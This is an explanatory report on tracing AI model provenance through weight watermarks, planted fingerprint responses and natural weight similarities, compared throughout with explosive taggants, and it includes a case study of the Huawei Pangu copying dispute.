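A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing any, by renting time on them in another country. Explosives have no equivalent, because the person who sets off a charge needs the material itself. A location check at the data centre would not detect the rental, because every chip would respond promptly from the address its owner had declared.

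American rules on renting AI chips are changing quickly. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict Chinese developers' use of overseas data centres, and Nvidia said it would apply the rule worldwide. Nvidia has also warned neoclouds to keep their Chinese clients to 49 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. The AI Overwatch Act, which Congress plans to attach to the defence bill, would further limit remote access.

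To enforce such limits, officials need to know who is renting the chips and, if the customer is a front company, who is behind it. The rental company's contracts, payment records and customer checks can help with that, but a chip's identifier cannot.

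## Can marks in model weights show where a model came from?

Marks in model weights can often show that one model derives from another, if investigators can examine the suspect model and nobody has worked hard to disguise it. In published tests, both deliberate marks and natural similarities have survived a good deal of further training. They point to the original model, but rarely to the person who copied or used it.

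### A theft that leaves nothing missing

Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can copy them as a file. A small model with 7 billion weights takes up only about 15 gigabytes. A quarry can discover that dynamite was stolen by checking its stock against its records, but a stock count can't reveal that a model was copied, because the owner still has the original. The first sign of the theft may be a suspiciously similar model somewhere else.

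An exact copy of a model is easy to recognise because its weights are identical. But people who reuse a model usually change it. They may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples), compress it by storing each weight less precisely, or merge it with another model by averaging the two sets of weights. A useful mark has to survive these changes, much as an identification taggant has to survive a blast.

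Much of this reuse is lawful, since developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights and often invite others to build on them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face held 2.9 million models in July 2026. Each model's page has an optional field for its parent model, and nobody verifies the entry. An earlier study that the paper cites found no documented parent for more than 60 percent of the models.

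### Watermarks, planted responses and natural fingerprints

A weight watermark is a signal that a model's owner deliberately places in its weights. Uchida and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017. The 2025 survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* describes later versions that better withstand further training and pruning, the removal of less important weights. Reading a watermark usually requires the suspect model's weights, though some watermarks can also be read from its outputs.

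An owner can instead train the model to answer certain secret, ordinary-looking prompts in slightly unusual ways. If another company later offers a copy to the public, the owner can test it with those prompts without seeing the weights.

Related models have similar weights and often give similar answers. This similarity is a natural fingerprint that an investigator can measure even if neither developer planned for it. Forensic laboratories similarly identify a smokeless powder without any taggant, from the size and shape of its unburned grains.

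### How many bits have to agree

A watermark is usually a string of bits, each 0 or 1. *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores 64 bits in facts the model already knows, such as that Paris is the capital of France. For each fact, it picks two random directions in the space of the model's internal states, one for 0 and one for 1. It then adjusts the weights so that the model's internal state on reading "Paris" moves towards the direction for the chosen bit, while the model still answers "France". To read the mark, the owner gives the suspect model the same facts and records which of the two directions each internal state is closer to.

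An unrelated model will also produce 64 readings, and about half of them will agree with the owner's bits by luck. The chance that at least m agree is

[C(64, m) + C(64, m + 1) + … + C(64, 64)] / 2^64

where C(64, j) is the number of ways to choose j bits out of 64.

| Bits that must agree | Chance that one unrelated model passes | Expected false matches among a million unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
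| All 64 | 1 in 18 billion billion | Practically none |
| 56 or more | 3 in 10 billion | 0.0003 |
| 51 or more | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 48 or more | 1 in 26,000 | 39 |

If the owner requires 56 matching bits, the chance of any false match across a million unrelated models is about 3 in 10,000. The threshold has the same purpose as the Swiss laboratory's ten-particle rule, but the owner can calculate the risk of error. A threshold of 51 would be strict enough for checking a single suspected model, but not for searching a million.

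The calculation assumes that the bits are independent and random. An owner can ensure this by tossing a coin for each bit and recording the results before releasing the model. The assumption fails if the owner adds redundancy to the mark so that some bits can correct others, or chooses the mark after seeing the model it is meant to match.

*MeMark* (2026) shows the danger of letting a claimant choose a key after seeing the model. It tests watermarks in spiking neural networks, which pass signals as brief pulses and are not language models. In calibration, the best unrelated key matched 50 of 64 bits, so the threshold became 51. Genuine keys matched at least 59 bits, and no random key passed. There were enough tests to put the false-positive rate below about 1 in 10,000, but the much smaller figure in the table comes only from the formula. When a claimant chose a key after inspecting an unmarked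 model, however, a 32-bit version of the test could accept the false claim.

A dated record of the key, held by someone other than the owner, would block this trick. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) makes false claims harder by computing the mark from the key with a hash, a function that is very hard to reverse, so a claimant cannot easily work backwards from a chosen mark to a key that produces it.

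### What a watermark survives

Dai and colleagues marked six language models with 7 to 14 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They fine-tuned the marked models on two public sets of instructions, compressed them to 8 bits per weight and merged them with other weights. When they read the 64-bit marks directly from the altered models, on average less than 1 percent of the bits were wrong. Reading the marks from the models' outputs was less reliable. In the worst case, a 256-bit mark after merging, about 4 percent of the bits were wrong.

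Despite this success, they recommend claiming ownership only if every bit matches, because an exact match by luck is practically impossible. That rule is stricter than necessary. In one of their tests of reading the mark from a model's outputs, three of five models had one wrong bit, so the rule would have rejected those true matches. Accepting 63 of 64 bits would have caught them, and an unrelated model would still pass only about 4 times in a billion billion.

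Two of the tests were easier than they sound. In the merging test, the researchers averaged the marked model's weights with those of a fine-tuned version of the same model, and the marked model contributed 70 percent of the average. Merging with an unrelated model would probably dilute the mark more. They also tested distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, by training the marked model to imitate an unmarked one. An owner would worry more about a new model trained to imitate the marked one, and the test doesn't cover that case.

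The marks also changed the models' scores on 15 standard tasks, by an average of 0.022 for 64-bit marks and 0.058 for 512-bit marks. Dai and colleagues call these changes negligible. If the scores run from 0 to 1, as is usual for such tasks, the changes are about 2 and 6 percentage points, and a developer competing for the best scores would care about 6 points. Since 64-bit marks already make false matches very rare, there is little reason to use 512 bits.

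Other watermarks have also survived compression. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100 percent detection after compression to 8 or 4 bits per weight, with one exception. Detection fell to 84 percent for a small Gemma model at 4 bits, in the version of the method that gives each user's copy a different mark.

### Secret prompts for each recipient

A planted response has to be unusual enough to identify the model but natural enough not to make it perform worse. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) use the original model to rank the possible next words after each secret prompt. To get a sensible but uncommon answer, they skip the most likely words and choose at random among the next three.

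In this way they planted 24,576 responses in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, without a significant drop in its benchmark score. Earlier methods had planted a few hundred at most. Further training erased some of the responses, but a model that started with 8,192 still gave more than 60 percent of them after fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions.

There is a trade-off between the marks' durability and the model's quality. With 1,024 planted responses and no safeguards for the model's other abilities, 97 percent of the responses survived fine-tuning and the model's benchmark score was 58.0. With the safeguards, the score rose to 61.1 but only 77 percent survived.

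An owner does not need every response to survive. If the owner sends M prompts and claims a match when more than m answers agree, the chance of a false claim is at most

exp(−(2 / M) × (m − M / k)²)

where k is the number of words from which the owner drew each answer at random. For k = 3, an unrelated model can expect to guess no more than a third of the answers. If the owner sends 100 prompts and requires more than 60 matches, the formula gives a limit of about 7 in 10 million. As with the coin tosses, this holds only if the random choices stay secret.

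The owner's prompts do not stay secret for long once the owner has to prove a claim. A dishonest company that learns the prompts can stop its model from answering them, so Nasery and colleagues assume that each prompt works only once. A stock of 24,576 prompts would then last for about 245 tests of 100 prompts each.

With such a large supply, an owner who shares a model with selected companies can also give each copy its own set of responses. A match then identifies the company that received the copy. Recipients could compare their copies to look for differences, so the researchers let the sets overlap at random. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and groups of three dishonest recipients, about 500 responses per copy were enough to identify at least one member of the group almost every time.

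### Comparing the weights themselves

Most models have no planted mark, so an investigator has to rely on natural similarities between models. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, make use of the random numbers from which training starts. Each layer of a model contains thousands of computing units in an arbitrary order. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps that order, so a unit in the fine-tuned model still resembles the one in the same position in the original. Two models that started from different random numbers have no such correspondence.

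The basic test works as follows:

1. Measure how similar the two models are, position by position.
2. Shuffle the units of one model at random and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times and count how often a shuffled version does at least as well as the real one.

If the models are independent, the real order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating all 999 shuffles. A faster version of the test can reach much smaller probabilities with fewer shuffles. An owner can trust these figures without trusting the other developer, because the calculation depends only on how the owner's own model was trained.

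Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 models with the same design as Llama 2, which form 210 pairs, and found all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained further on 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. For models with different designs, they developed another test, which gives no exact guarantee but separated related from unrelated pairs in their experiments. They could also use it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to start the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

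Bin Adil and Aamir have turned several published methods into a free tool. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 7-billion-weight model instead of the whole file, and compares the sample with a database of possible parent models. They tested 15 models with documented origins against eight possible parents. The tool found all 13 true relationships and reported none among the 107 unrelated pairs.

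That is a good result, but 107 pairs are too few to establish a very low error rate. By a standard calculation, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 2.8 percent. Even at 1 percent, a search through a million unrelated models would produce about 10,000 false matches. The tool is therefore better suited to checking a model already under suspicion than to searching for suspect models. Its makers treat a false accusation as the worst error, and the tool labels uncertain cases "suggestive, not conclusive".

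The same sample can show what went into a merged model. A merged model is roughly a weighted average of its parents, so an investigator who knows all the parents can recover their proportions from the samples. In one test, the estimates came within 0.011 of the published proportions. Explosives investigators cannot do this when two batches coded by bead ratios mix.

All these tests have limits against someone who wants to hide a model's origin. That person may be able to remove or disguise a fingerprint, and Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust. Distillation, in which a new model learns from an old one's answers, is another gap. The new model starts from its own random numbers, so Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent.

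### Recognising a model by its answers

When a company offers a model only over the internet, outsiders can compare its answers but not its weights. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, sent 94 models requests such as "Name a sound" and "Name a poet", and recorded how often each model gave each one-word answer. The method then picks the model most likely to have produced a new set of answers. With 40 answers, it chose the right model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for guessing.

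Added instructions can change a model's answers. When Parikh told the models to act as a helpful assistant or a friendly character, the method's accuracy in identifying them fell by 6 to 16 percentage points. The method also always picks from a fixed set of models, so it will misidentify a model outside that set as the most similar one in it.

The method can be useful when there is other evidence. In one audit, Parikh checked 96 services that claimed to run particular open models, and 92 matched the claimed model. One service sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave answers like those of Gemma 4, a Google model. Its answers also identified the model as Gemma 4, and it charged for the number of tokens that Gemma 4 would use. Together, these facts are strong evidence that the service was running Gemma 4 instead.

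Similar answers alone are weaker evidence of descent. Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Parikh concluded that they answer alike, but not that one derives from the other. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers more rigorous tests that work without the suspected model's weights. These tests give exact error rates, but they are costly to run and require the original model's training data, which developers rarely disclose.

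### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight language model with 72 billion weights. It is a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which only part of the model processes each token. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted Yoon, Chun and colleagues' *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), which accused Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from its competitor Alibaba. The paper alleges that Huawei used "upcycling", which converts an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and then trains it further. The paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the technology site TMTPost that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

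The accusation rests mainly on a comparison of four curves from each model. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, large tables of weights that help the model relate words to one another. For each matrix, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely its numbers are spread. They plotted this spread from the first layer to the last, put the curves on a common scale and calculated the correlation between the two models' curves. A correlation of 1 would mean the curves had identical shapes.

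The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of 12 models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The curves also stayed similar in several cases where a developer had openly built one model from another, including a Qwen model made by upcycling.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the claim on 5 July, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, but an archived copy remained available.

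Critics also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team. The notice shows that Huawei reused some of the Qwen team's code, which Huawei did not dispute. According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, the lab said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. A company can use another's code and still train its own weights, so the notice is weak evidence of where Pangu's weights came from.

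The correlations are stronger evidence, but they do not prove derivation. Correlations between Qwen models ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues regard as natural variation even among models that share training methods. Pangu's score of 0.927 is close to the top of that range, so Huawei might have got a high correlation by following a similar recipe. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which uses a different fingerprint, also finds that models from the same series resemble one another because they share a design and training process. But its scores for Qwen models and their known derivatives were even higher, at about 0.999. Pangu's score cannot be compared directly with that figure because the two scales differ.

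The comparison group of twelve models also forms only 66 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models reach 0.927 by chance. Each curve reduces the millions of weights in a layer to a single number, discarding most of the information that a direct comparison could use. Yoon and colleagues also give two different figures for how much further training their fingerprint survived, 13 trillion tokens in one part of the paper and 15 trillion in another. This inconsistency doesn't change the correlations, but it suggests that nobody had checked the paper carefully.

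Huawei's denial is not independent evidence either. Training logs and early saved copies of the model could have supported it if an outside expert had examined them. So could a test designed for models with different structures, such as the one Zhu and colleagues had published in February. A year later, Bin Adil and Aamir noted that newspapers in several countries had covered the dispute, but that no neutral party could repeat the analysis. Few accounts were wholly detached, and the South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. The published evidence justified an investigation but was too weak to establish that Huawei had copied the model.

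### How marks in weights compare with taggants

Marking a model is cheap compared with marking explosives. Dai and colleagues needed about five minutes of computing to add and check a 64-bit mark, and every later copy of the file carries the mark at no extra cost, whereas an explosives manufacturer has to buy more taggant for every pound it sells. The main burdens on a model's developer are any loss of performance and the work of keeping keys and investigating matches.

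The comparisons below are inferences from the two sets of facts. A tagged bomb scatters its code at the scene, where investigators can collect it. If someone uses a model to write a fraudulent email, none of the model's weights end up in the email, so investigators have to find the model, or a service that runs it, before they can look for a mark. They have no opportunity to look if the criminal runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

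Even a mark that is read perfectly identifies only the model's source, not its user. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same mark, just as every buyer of Red Dot powder gets the same red grains. A developer that shares a model with only a few companies can narrow the search by putting a different mark in each company's copy. But that company may have had its copy stolen, as may the last legal buyer of an explosive. A mark in the weights also spreads with every copy, whereas the secret key in an AI chip stays with one piece of hardware.

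Lawful reuse makes matches harder to interpret. If one company builds on a marked open model and a thief steals the result, the original developer's mark shows only that the stolen model is one of many derived from the open model. The company would need its own mark to show that the thief took its version.

Unmarked models are a greater problem than unmarked explosives. A bomber can use old, untagged dynamite only once, and under the 1991 convention governments could expect unmarked plastic explosive to run out. But any number of people can use a single unmarked open-weight model for as long as they want. They may come to prefer newer models, but if even one developer released a capable new model without a mark, users would have an alternative to all the marked ones.

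*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that regulators have begun to take up watermarks on generated text, which is a separate technique from marking the weights themselves. When such a text watermark was trained into a model's weights in *OpenMarkX* (2025), detection fell to 70 percent after 300 steps of further training and 37 percent after 1,500, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. A requirement to mark the weights themselves would need a trusted body to record keys before models are released and to repeat disputed tests. It would also need an agreed threshold for a match, because a developer accused of copying could otherwise dispute what the score means, as in the Pangu case.
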